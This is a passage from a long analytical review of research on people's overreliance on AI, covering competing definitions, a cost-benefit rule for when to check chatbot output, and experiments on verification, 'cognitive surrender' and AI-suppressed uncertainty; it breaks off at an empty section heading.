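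Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, in which a person relies appropriately if she accepts the AI's recommendation when it can be expected to do better than she would, and rejects it otherwise. Suppose people get a task right 60% of the time and the AI gets it right 99.999% of the time. Someone who is unsure of the answer should follow the AI, and her decision is still appropriate in the rare case where the AI is wrong.

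The 2024 Microsoft synthesis also favours this standard for generative AI. The standard gives a better result for the traveller, who had good reason to expect the train to run. The lawyer can still be faulted if he could have been expected to find sound precedents more reliably than the chatbot. The charity should be judged by whether its staff or the model would be expected to write the better bid, and the empty fund is irrelevant.

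It is hard to say what the expectation should rest on. Fok and Weld list several possibilities, including the AI's past performance and the details of the case at hand. A photographer may know that a camera's automatic exposure is usually accurate but often fails in snow, and override it there. Few users know this much about a chatbot that handles thousands of kinds of task. If we judge people by their own expectations, someone who greatly overestimates a chatbot can never overrely on it. We could instead judge them by the chatbot's actual success rate, but somebody would first have to measure that rate for the task in question.

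The standard also does not cover partly correct answers, although Passi and colleagues present it as covering them. Its only options are to accept or reject an answer. The lawyer's best course was probably to use the chatbot's list and look up each case, so a usable standard must also specify how much checking is worth the effort.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), by Guo and colleagues, makes the idea more precise by comparing people's decisions with a rational benchmark. It distinguishes the loss caused by relying on the AI too much or too little from the loss caused by failing to tell which cases call for it. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment on AI advice, most of the loss came from failing to tell the cases apart, which can happen even when people follow the AI about as often as they should.

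Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, ask instead whether reliance is warranted at the moment of use. They point out that a user may accept a correct answer because she has examined the evidence or because the interface encourages deference, and that both look the same in a behavioural score. Their conditions apply to the system, which must communicate its limits, let users inspect and contest its output, and treat them as people whose knowledge counts. These conditions explain what a chatbot must do for the lawyer, but they do not settle what to say about him if it links to every case and he opens none. Karnatak and colleagues also say they offer principles, not a validated measuring instrument.

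Liu and colleagues argue that outcome measures cannot separate "active rational reliance" from "passive blind compliance", so they recorded the mouse and keyboard activity of 77 people who used a chatbot to answer a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. The chatbot's answers contained planted misinformation. People who overrelied more tended to skip the instructions and copy whole passages, and sometimes adopted false information even after questioning it. Those who overrelied less read the task carefully at the start and edited what they pasted.

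However, Liu and colleagues decided who had overrelied by looking at how much of the planted misinformation reached the final answers. They therefore needed an outcome measure to identify the behaviour that was supposed to be a better indicator of overreliance than outcomes. They also told participants to use the chatbot and set time limits that made its help necessary, so some of the copying may reflect the instructions.

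Overreliance is therefore better defined by a standard fixed in advance, but outcomes are still needed as evidence. One lawyer's victory is weak evidence about whether he should have checked his precedents. Comparing the results of a thousand lawyers who filed unchecked lists with those of a thousand who filed checked ones would provide much stronger evidence.

### Overreliance and overdependence

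Ibrahim and colleagues also separate overreliance, which is a failure of judgment in a particular instance, from overdependence. Overdependence is a pattern that can develop when people keep using AI for tasks they could do themselves and let it replace their judgment, learning and autonomy. Either can occur without the other. A person who consults a chatbot once and takes the wrong dose of medicine on its advice has overrelied without being dependent. A manager who has a chatbot write every difficult email may lose the ability to write them, even if none of the emails is bad.

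Overreliance and overdependence require different evidence. An experimenter can detect overreliance in a single session by planting an error, but detecting overdependence requires following people over time and, ideally, seeing how they manage when the tool is taken away. A definition based on the outcome of each task would exclude the manager, because every email succeeds.

Ibrahim and colleagues accept that losing a skill is not always serious. People who rely on calculators may become slower at mental arithmetic, but calculators are highly reliable and arithmetic is a narrow skill. They worry more about language models because the models are less reliable and the skills at risk, such as critical reasoning and writing, are ones people need to notice a model's mistakes. If they are right, overdependence would make later overreliance more likely. Studies of single decisions cannot test this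 hypothesis because it concerns years of use.

### Counting overreliance in the AI Incident Database

Ibrahim and colleagues used the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports of harm or near-harm involving AI, to show that overreliance occurs outside laboratories. They used three language models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify whether each of 1,339 incidents involved overreliance, based on its title and description. They counted an incident only if all three models classified it as overreliance, which left 147 incidents, or 11%, between 2015 and 2025. The yearly number rose as AI spread, and these incidents made up a sustained share of all those reported.

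One of the researchers then classified 100 incidents by hand without seeing the models' labels. The two sets of labels agreed in 78 cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.53, a moderate level. The paper states that the models had labelled half of this sample as overreliance, but its statistics imply 37 such incidents. The researcher confirmed 26 of these and found another 11 among the remaining 63. If the same rates held across the database, the true number of overreliance incidents would be nearer 310 than 147. This calculation is rough, but it shows that the exact figure is unreliable. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend using the labels only to describe trends.

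Even a perfect count would not show how often people overrely, because the database contains only cases that went wrong and that somebody reported. The lucky lawyer, for example, would never appear in it. A rise in reports may reflect wider use of AI or more attention from journalists. The incidents involve AI systems of every kind, so the total does not show that language models are worse than older systems.

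The count also does not use the outcome definition. The instructions to the three models described overreliance as trusting AI "without adequate verification or oversight" and listed automation complacency as an example. This is a standard for people's behavior and is close to the older concepts. It is a sensible choice for a count, since the outcome definition would have included nearly every incident in which someone relied on an AI system with bad results. As a result, however, the paper's only count of overreliance does not support its new definition.

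### The link to the older evidence

Defenders of the old concepts can object that a definition this broad no longer describes what the earlier researchers studied. Parasuraman and Manzey attributed the older failures to divided attention, which does not explain the charity's bid or the traveller's train. If those cases also count as overreliance, learning what causes or remedies one case gives no reason to expect the same in another.

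In Qazi's trial, even the physicians who received unaltered advice did not always reach the right diagnosis. Under the outcome definition, any of them who relied on sound advice and still reached a wrong diagnosis overrelied, as did physicians who adopted a planted error. Comparing the two groups was informative because the researchers knew which advice was wrong, and the outcome definition discards that information.

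Ibrahim and colleagues still use the older research. They draw on automation bias and complacency to explain why people overrely, describe overreliance as typically unintentional, and recommend controlled studies with planted errors, among other methods. They also accept that researchers can still judge reliance against known answers where such answers exist. But they apply the outcome definition to factual questions as well, so the same case can count as overreliance by one standard and not by the other.

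So far the new definition does not seem to have replaced the old one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which repeats much of the relevant passage from *Show me the evidence*, cites Ibrahim and colleagues for the common definition, not the one they propose. This is only one example, but the citation reflects a reasonable reading of their paper. Their case against the older measures is strong, and whether users get what they wanted is worth measuring. Researchers could report cases where they don't as "failure after reliance" and keep "overreliance" for what people do with the information they have. They could then still compare a chatbot user who ignores contrary evidence with a student in Skitka's experiment who ignored a gauge.

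## The view that reliance should be judged by the cost of checking

A student in Skitka's experiment could check the automated aid by glancing at a gauge. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a 60-page contract may need an hour to check the summary, and if she always spends that hour, the chatbot saves her little time. Another view of overreliance starts from this difference and holds that accepting an output unchecked is a fault only when checking it would have been worth the time and effort, whether or not the output turned out to be wrong.

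Unlike Fok and Weld's accept-or-reject standard, this view offers a way to decide how much effort to spend checking an answer first.

### A rule for when to check

Let *p* be the chance that an output contains an error and *L* the loss the error will cause if nobody catches it. Let *d* be the share of such errors that a check catches and *c* the cost of the check, in the same unit as *L*. A user who doesn't check expects to lose *p* × *L*. A user who checks pays *c* for certain and still suffers the loss if there is an error that the check misses. Her expected cost is therefore *c* + (1 − *d*) × *p* × *L*. Checking is the cheaper course when

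*c* + (1 − *d*) × *p* × *L* < *p* × *L*

which simplifies to

*d* × *p* × *L* > *c*

The left side is the loss that the check can be expected to prevent.

Suppose an office worker has a chatbot summarise a budget. The summary has a 5% chance of containing an error, and a 10-minute check would catch 80% of errors. If an error would take 200 minutes to fix later, the check saves an expected 0.8 × 0.05 × 200 = 8 minutes. That is less than the 10 minutes it takes, so he should skip it. If an error would take 600 minutes to fix, the check saves an expected 24 minutes, so he should do it. The check breaks even when an error would take 250 minutes to fix.

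The rule is a simplification that assumes correcting a caught error takes no time and a check never raises a false alarm. It also treats a sure loss of 10 minutes as equivalent to a 5% chance of losing 200 minutes, so someone who particularly fears rare disasters should check more often than the rule implies.

The main attraction of this view is that it lets us judge reliance before anyone knows the outcome. A worker who skips the check when 200 minutes are at stake will accept a faulty summary one time in 20, but on this view he has not overrelied even when that happens. The lawyer who used a list of precedents he never opened did overrely, even though he won his case, because looking up a case takes minutes and filing an invented one can do a lawyer far more harm than losing that time.

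### Two ways to skip a check that was worth making

In the budget example with 600 minutes at stake, people can go wrong for two quite different reasons.

One user believes the chatbot makes errors 1% of the time, when the true rate is 5%. He computes 0.8 × 0.01 × 600 = 4.8 minutes and skips the check. His reasoning is sound but his estimate of the error rate is wrong, which is close to what Lee and See call overtrust. Learning the true rate should change his behaviour.

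Another user knows the true error rate but would bear only a quarter of the loss, because her colleagues would do most of the repair work. For her, *L* is 150 minutes, so the check would save her an average of 0.8 × 0.05 × 150 = 6 minutes, and she skips it. It would have saved her colleagues another 18 minutes on average, so it was worth making for the office as a whole. Warning her that chatbots make mistakes won't help, because she already knows. For her to check, she would have to bear more of the loss, or her employer would have to give her time for checking.

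The law sometimes shifts the loss in this way to someone who was in a position to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes how a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot. Courts in several jurisdictions have also sanctioned lawyers for filing AI-generated documents with invented citations.

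### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed the cost-benefit account of overreliance in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* to explain how people behave. Earlier experiments had found that people accepted an AI system's wrong answers just as often when the system explained them. Some researchers blamed cognitive bias, but Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that the explanations had been too much work to check. For example, reading an AI's explanation of its answer about a passage can take as much effort as reading the passage.

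To test this, they asked 731 people online to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in a pilot. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's path, either highlighted on the maze or written as a list of directions. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could catch the mistake. The table shows the results of four of the five experiments.

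| Change | Effect on acceptance of wrong suggestions |
|---|---|
| Medium mazes instead of easy ones, with only the suggestion shown | Increased |
| Highlighted path added | Decreased in hard mazes, with no clear change in easy or medium ones |
| Written directions instead of a highlighted path | Increased in medium and hard mazes |
| Path coloured blue after it crossed a wall | Fell to zero among the 15 people who saw it |
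| Bonus of 50 cents per correct maze instead of 1 cent | Decreased |

In the fifth experiment, 76 people could spend part of their pay on an explanation. They spent more when the maze was harder. They also valued a highlighted path more than written directions, by about 19 credits out of 100, or just under two cents.

These results show that people respond to costs and rewards, and the researchers had registered most of their predictions in advance. Two of those predictions failed: that highlighting would also help in medium mazes, and that its effect in hard mazes would depend on how inclined a person was to take on demanding mental tasks. The experiments also cover only part of the rule. Larger mazes raised the cost of checking, and the bonus raised the loss from a mistake. Highlighting made checking easier and more likely to succeed, so its effects on *c* and *d* are hard to separate.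 No experiment tested whether people check more when the AI is wrong more often. Participants did not know the AI's accuracy, and during the main task they did not learn whether their answers were correct.

Evidence that people respond to the effort of checking also does not show that they respond correctly. Many of the skipped checks may have been reasonable. If the AI is wrong on a fifth of mazes and a correct answer pays one cent, even a perfect check is worth only a fifth of a cent on average. If a correct answer pays 50 cents, the check is worth about 10 cents, or half a minute's work at the standard pay of $4 for 20 minutes. Vasconcelos and colleagues counted every accepted wrong suggestion as overreliance, but on the view that checking must be worth the effort, some of those acceptances were reasonable.

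The cost-benefit account can explain both the bonus result and Beck and colleagues' finding that a bonus did not make people more accurate at checking emissions figures, though the two seem to conflict. Beck and colleagues' bonus went only to the most accurate 10%, so one more careful check was unlikely to earn anyone money. In the maze experiment, every correct answer earned money. However, such an explanation is easier to find after seeing the results.

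### Tests with language models

Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes, which have one right exit and where a path through a wall is plainly wrong. They left open whether their results carry over to generated text, where an explanation of a wrong answer can read as well as one of a right answer.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered questions with a language model's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Blanchard and colleagues interpret the difference in terms of the effort of checking. A source reduces that effort, whereas an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. This fits the maze results, in which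 written directions helped no more than having no explanation.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a measure called error verifiability, which assesses whether a model's justification helps users judge if its answer is correct. A justification could score badly even if users found it clear and persuasive.

How a system displays its uncertainty also affects checking. In an experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants could follow links or search the web before accepting a model's response. When the display showed the uncertainty of the whole response, they did less outside checking of correct responses than of incorrect ones, as the rule would recommend if the display tracked the chance of error. Participants who saw uncertainty attached to relations within the response reported using the links less, and one said the tool had already summarised all the key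 information. More detail about uncertainty may therefore lead people to think the checking has been done.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports less favourable evidence. The researchers gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on existing attitudes, such as their trust in chatbots, and less on properties of the answer. Some always checked and others never did, whereas a person following the rule would check only some answers, unless all of them seemed equally risky.

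That exception may matter here. The questions were all short factual ones, and participants earned 10 pence per question, apparently whether or not they answered correctly. Nothing in the design would give them a reason to check one answer more than another. Those who always checked often thought the questions were too hard for the chatbot, which suggests that people differed in their estimates of *p*. The experiment is good evidence that personal habits matter, but it gives little evidence about whether people would check more if they could lose their job over a mistake.

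Most other studies are also limited as tests of the rule. Blanchard and colleagues list 18 experiments on how people use AI advice and classify only six as examining verification. The maze experiments are among the other 12, because Vasconcelos and colleagues inferred from people's answers whether they had checked. None of the studies in the review compared topics with different stakes, so the claim that people check more when more is at stake rests largely on their own reports.

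### What people say they check

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, collected written answers from 192 people, most of them in Germany or Switzerland, between December 2024 and January 2025. Among those who used language models, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. A quarter said they decided whether to check based on the likely consequences of a mistake. They checked material for university essays or work, but not general knowledge or facts that were unimportant to them. One respondent was more likely to check when a wrong answer would have a greater impact, when the answer seemed illogical, and when they didn't know enough to judge it.

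A larger American survey had similar results. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues questioned 1,503 people in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did. Some checked because the task was for work or because a mistake would embarrass them. Among those who did not check, some used AI only for unimportant things, some trusted it, and some said checking defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time. In another survey, described in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of people said high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check.

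People probably check less than these figures suggest, because it is easier to tell a researcher that you check than to do it every day. Some of Ryser and colleagues' respondents said that they verified everything but also admitted to accepting the model's summaries uncritically. The same paper cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. The surveys asked different questions of different people, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

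Students' intentions seem to follow a similar pattern. Du (2026), in *Examining University Students' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) Verification Intention*, found that willingness to verify depended on both recognising a risk and feeling able to deal with it. In terms of the rule, a student who thinks errors are likely and serious may still not check if she doubts she would find them.

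Such doubts can be justified, because a person can check diligently and still have a low *d*. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of students endorsed verification, but they reported less growth in their ability to judge whether an output was accurate. In interviews analysed in *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), participants in a September 2025 hackathon also mentioned both line-by-line review and a limited ability to verify.

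Users also choose whether to use the tool at all, which the rule leaves out. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study of long-term users, points out that a language model saves time only if prompting, verifying and repairing take less work than the old method. Some of its participants stopped using the model for tasks it could in principle perform. If a letter takes 12 minutes to write by hand, but 3 minutes to prompt and 10 to check, writing it by hand may be the sensible choice. Judging the user only on whether she checked would miss that choice.

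### Cheap checks and full checks

People can usually choose something between a thorough check and none, such as skimming an answer for anything odd, opening one of its links or asking a second chatbot. Suppose that in the budget example, a two-minute check would catch half of the errors. The table shows the expected loss that each check prevents, minus the time it takes.

| | Error would cost 200 minutes | Error would cost 600 minutes |
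|---|---|---|
| **Two-minute check that catches 50% of errors** | 3 minutes gained | 13 minutes gained |
| **Ten-minute check that catches 80% of errors** | 2 minutes lost | 14 minutes gained |

With 200 minutes at stake, the worker was right to skip the full check but would be wrong to skip the two-minute one, so the length of the full check is a weak excuse for not checking at all. With 600 minutes at stake, the full check is only slightly better. The rule should therefore compare the available checks with one another as well as with not checking.

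A quick check can also help a user decide whether to make a full one. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study this in *When to Trust the Cheap Check* for language models that solve problems step by step. A quick automatic check scores each answer, and a more demanding full check, such as careful inspection by a person, determines whether the answer is right. They prove that if the score is an accurate probability of being right, the best policy has two thresholds. The user accepts answers above the higher threshold, rejects those below the lower one and makes the full check for those in between.

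In the budget example, suppose the full check takes 10 minutes and never fails, accepting a wrong summary loses 600 minutes, and rejecting a correct one means spending 60 minutes redoing the work by hand. If *w* is the probability that the summary is right, the expected loss of time is (1 − *w*) × 600 minutes for accepting it, *w* × 60 for rejecting it, and 10 for checking it. Accepting loses the least time when *w* is above about 98%, and rejecting loses the least when *w* is below about 17%.

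The score must also separate good answers from bad ones. A quick check that gives every summary a 95% chance of being right may be accurate on average, but it doesn't help anyone find the wrong ones. Kiyani and colleagues call this second property sharpness, and a user's sense that something looks wrong often lacks it. In the American survey, 11% of those who answered the question about checking said they checked if a result looked suspicious, seemed absurd or contradicted what they knew. Fluent text can pass such a test even when it is false, and Kelley and colleagues warn that the test fails when an output's only errors are ones the user can't easily spot.

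Web searches are not a reliable remedy either. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who consulted another AI source tended to be more accurate, but people who used traditional web search did not. This shows that time spent checking is a poor measure of how many errors a check catches. It does not prove that a second chatbot is the better check, because participants chose their own sources.

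Several small checks can sometimes do better than one large one. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an organiser checking a conference schedule for conflicts. If there are 20 requirements and the schedule violates one, checking five at random has a one-in-four chance of finding the problem. Each check is easy, so the organiser is less likely to make a mistake than if she reviewed the whole schedule at once. But every additional check is another chance to reject a sound schedule by mistake, and it leaves less effort for the others. Zhang and colleagues work out conditions under which a series of small checks meets a target for both missed problems and mistaken rejections, while a single full check with the same effort does not.

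Their result is mathematical, and their simulations involved no people. It also requires that each check have a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim. That minimum can be known for a schedule with a list of requirements, but usually not for a legal memo, because the memo's worst fault may be an omitted argument, which no sample of its sentences would reveal.

### What happens as errors become rarer

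Better models lower the error rate, *p*, so it becomes rational to skip more checks. With 600 minutes at stake and the original 10-minute check, checking is no longer worthwhile once *p* falls below about 2.1%. On this view, a person who then stops checking is not complacent, because less monitoring is now warranted.

Judging reliance this way can mean that a more accurate model leads to more uncaught errors. Suppose a company produces 1,000 summaries with an error rate of 5%. Its staff check them all and catch 40 of the 50 errors. A better model then lowers the error rate to 2%. A check now prevents only 9.6 minutes of expected loss, so the staff stop checking, and all 20 errors get through, twice as many as before. But the average time spent or lost per summary falls from 16 minutes to 12 because nobody spends time checking. The company is better off, although its clients may not be if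 they bear the losses from the errors.

The remaining errors may also be harder to find. Obvious mistakes, such as a date in the wrong century, are the easiest for developers and users to notice and correct. If those disappear first, the rest will be more plausible, and *d* will fall along with *p*. At an error rate of 3%, a check that catches 80% of errors prevents 14.4 minutes of expected loss and is still worthwhile. If it catches only half, it prevents 9 minutes and is no longer worth making. More careful or better-informed checking could be worthwhile again, but it usually takes more time.

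There is little direct evidence on how people respond to such changes. Kelley and colleagues suggest that users' inclination to check may change as mistakes become fewer or subtler, but their survey covers a single week. Some respondents said they had checked at first and stopped as they came to trust the AI. That could be a sensible response to a good record, or they could have missed the errors, since someone who doesn't notice mistakes will believe there are few. People who knowingly stop checking AI agents face the same problem.

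### Unknown quantities and easy excuses

The most practical objection is that users seldom know *p*, *d* or *L*. A chatbot's error rate on cooking questions is a poor guide to its error rate on tax questions. Several of Kelley and colleagues' respondents asked for information such as how often AI is wrong and which categories are more reliable. Users also learn about errors mainly by checking, so someone who wrongly believes that *p* is 1% and never checks may not discover the mistake. The loss is also hard to estimate, because the same wrong figure could be harmless in a draft and ruinous in a contract.

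The algorithm that Kiyani and colleagues designed sometimes makes the full check at random, even when the quick score is well above or below the thresholds, and uses the results to adjust those thresholds. An office could similarly pick one in every 20 summaries at random and check it fully, even if it looks fine. Any one of these checks might not be worth the effort, but together they would show how often the chatbot is wrong and whether that is changing. This is easier for an organisation than for an individual, who may ask a chatbot about a subject only once.

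Even so, the rule leaves out some benefits of checking. Checking a calculation may help an accountant keep the skills she needs to notice later mistakes, but the rule considers only the loss from today's error. One could add this benefit, but nobody knows how many minutes of checking it is worth.

A more serious objection is that the rule can be used to excuse almost any neglect after the fact. Suppose a user skipped the check when 600 minutes were at stake and the summary proved wrong. His defender can say that he thought the error rate was below 2%, that he expected the check to catch less than a third of errors, or that he was so busy that 10 minutes mattered as much to him as 25 normally would. Any of these would make skipping the check rational, and claims about what someone believed or how busy he felt are hard to disprove. If such claims are always accepted, no skipped check will ever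 count as overreliance.

The cost-benefit account has the same weakness when it is used to explain behaviour. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because some tasks were too easy and some explanations too hard to follow. That may be right, but they did not measure the effort those experiments required. Their own maze studies are more convincing because the researchers varied the costs and predicted the direction of the effect beforehand.

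The same discipline makes the rule more useful for judging people. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors overrely on AI-written summaries could first measure how often the summaries are wrong, how many errors a check catches and how long a check takes. When it estimates the loss from a mistake, it should count harm to patients as well as trouble for the doctor. It could then decide, before anyone knows which summaries are wrong, which ones doctors should check. A doctor who skips a required check because she believes the error rate is 1% may have a good excuse if the hospital never told her it was higher, but she has still relied on the summary more than she should.

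## The view that generative AI produces a different kind of deference

The most radical view of generative AI holds that its users often never form a judgment of their own to compare with the machine's. According to this view, they hand over the reasoning itself, as well as the cue or recommendation, and the terms "automation bias" and "complacency" do not describe this. By contrast, a student who obeyed Skitka's aid could have read the gauges, and an office worker who accepts an unchecked summary could have read the budget, so both could have formed their own judgment.

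The main statement of this view is *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a preprint from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. Shaw and Nave take a common division of thought into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate, and add a System 3, which is reasoning that an AI system carries out outside the brain. They use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting the AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberation.

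### Surrender, offloading and automation bias

Shaw and Nave distinguish surrender from cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates a particular task to a tool for a reason. An accountant who adds a column of figures with a calculator offloads the arithmetic, but she still thinks before and after using it. She chooses the figures, knows why she is adding them and may notice if the total is absurd. A person who surrenders briefly takes in the question, passes it to the AI and gives the reply as her own answer, without deliberating at any point. In *Cognitive Surrender*, a blog post about software engineering, Osmani (2026) describes offloading as delegating to the AI while "still owning the answer".

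Shaw and Nave distinguish automation bias, which concerns specific errors of omission or commission, from surrender, a broader disposition to depend on a machine for one's judgments. They think surrender can be rational, since deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy.

Their larger claim is about human thinking in general. In Wharton Executive Education's (2026) summary, System 3 influences today's decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. The evidence in the preprint is much narrower, because it comes from three experiments with one kind of puzzle.

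### The puzzle experiments

The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents. If it cost 10 cents, which is the tempting answer, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people seven puzzles of this type each. Most participants could open a chat window within the survey and question GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the others, each time with a short explanation. Participants could then enter any answer they wanted.

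In the main sample of the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot. In the third experiment, everyone could use it on every puzzle except one, which was placed at random and served as the baseline. Some of these participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. The table shows the share of correct answers.

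| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| **Third experiment, no rewards or feedback** | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| **Third experiment, rewards and feedback** | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Unlike Qazi's trial of physicians, these experiments have an unaided baseline, so they separate the benefit of good advice from the harm of bad advice. In the first experiment, the benefit was about 25 points and the harm was about 14. Participants opened the chat on only about 53% of the puzzles, and both figures are averages over all the puzzles, so they understate the effect on people who read the advice.

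In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without a chatbot, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people under the time limit who opened the chat at least twice, accuracy was 12.1% when the chatbot was wrong and 71.3% when it was right, which is higher than the 46.9% for people who had neither a chatbot nor a time limit.

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, participants with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those without it. The chatbot group's accuracy averaged about 51% across right and wrong advice, five points above the unaided group's. Confidence therefore rose more than twice as much as accuracy, although the unaided group was already overconfident by about 20 points. In the third experiment, participants were no less confident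 when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

### Why both 73% and 80% circulate

In the preprint's first experiment, participants followed the chatbot's wrong answer 79.8% of the time. The rate across all three experiments was lower, at 73.2%, partly because rewards and feedback reduced acceptance of wrong answers to 57.9%.

Both figures count only puzzles on which the participant opened the chat and the chatbot was wrong. Press coverage often omits this condition. For example, the summary of *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* (Constantin, 2026) states that people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time. In the first experiment, participants opened the chat on 52.8% of the puzzles for which the chatbot had a wrong answer ready, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of all such puzzles (0.528 × 0.798).

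Even with the condition stated, the figures overstate how much the chatbot changed people's answers. Its wrong advice was always the answer that the puzzle already tempts people to give. If a participant thinks "10 cents", opens the chat to check and reads the same answer, Shaw and Nave would count her as surrendering, although she had reached that answer herself.

People without the chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Suppose all of those mistakes were the tempting answer, and the people who opened the chat would have done about as well alone as everyone else. Then, of every 80 wrong answers that matched the chatbot's, about 54 would have occurred without it. The true number is probably somewhat lower, since some unaided mistakes must have been different answers. Wrong advice did harm, because accuracy fell below the baseline, but the fall in accuracy measures that harm better than the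 acceptance rate does.

The measure of offloading is stranger, because it counts people who did the work themselves instead of successfully delegating it. When the chatbot was wrong, Shaw and Nave classified a participant as offloading if she rejected its answer and gave the right one. Someone who copied a wrong total from a faulty calculator would count as surrendering on this measure, even though using a calculator is Shaw and Nave's own example of offloading. The measure also can't classify people who followed correct advice, whether or not they had thought about it.

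### Losing the option to say "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, point out that Shaw and Nave recorded whether people were right or wrong, but not whether they withheld an answer. In their own five experiments, with 3,132 people, the main outcome was whether people withheld an answer.

Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues wanted questions that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would get wrong, so they chose details that online text was unlikely to mention. The model answered incorrectly almost every time.

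In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult the model declined 6%. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the second experiment used answers it had generated earlier. In that experiment, the shares were 44% without AI and 3% with it.

The remaining three experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request.

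| | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Third experiment, no money** | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| **Third experiment, money** | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| **Fourth experiment, no money** | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| **Fourth experiment, money** | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| **Last experiment, no money** | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| **Last experiment, money** | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

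Without money at stake, access to AI cut the average share of correct answers in these three experiments from 27.5% to 9.2%. Wrong answers rose from about 45% of all questions to about 89%. Roughly 26 points of that increase came from fewer refusals to answer, and the other 18 from fewer correct answers. Some people must therefore have given up a correct answer that they knew or could have guessed, so the AI did more than fill gaps in their knowledge.

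Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence only in the third experiment. Without money at stake, average confidence on a 100-point scale was 29.6 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it. With money at stake, the figures were 37.7 and 73.5. These results, from a different task and model, independently support the rise in confidence that Shaw and Nave found.

Money helped a little. People with AI asked for advice less often and got more answers right when money was at stake. In the fourth experiment, participants saw a reminder of the payments before every question, and the share who declined rose by nine percentage points without AI and six with it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on declining, but none of the three experiments confirmed this.

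Under the payment rule, and using the averages from the fourth experiment, a person without AI would lose about 3 cents over the six questions and a person with AI would lose about 36 cents, so both would have done better to decline every question.

### Questions chosen because the AI fails

The results do not show how often AI misleads people about films. In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues put the same questions to three more capable models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question, about a car in an Italian comedy, but were often right about the others. No one has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when AI advice is usually correct.

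Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop in declining cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants did not know that the researchers had selected questions the model would fail. Someone who has found chatbots reliable on films has a reason to accept an answer and feel fairly confident in it, so relying on the model could be sensible if we judge reliance by what a user could expect.

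The scoring has two smaller weaknesses. Marcoccia and colleagues counted blank responses and random typing as declining, so some of the people who declined may not have bothered to answer. Two of the 18 stored AI answers also contained a word that counted as correct under the marking scheme, although the researchers describe all 18 as incorrect. These words were "white", in an answer describing the team's kit in *Bend It Like Beckham* as white with dark blue trim, and "green", for the turtle in *Momo*. A participant who copied the key word from every stored answer would have got about 11% right on average, so much of the small share that AI users got right may also have come from copying. This second weakness doesn't affect the results on declining.

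### How much the older concept already covers

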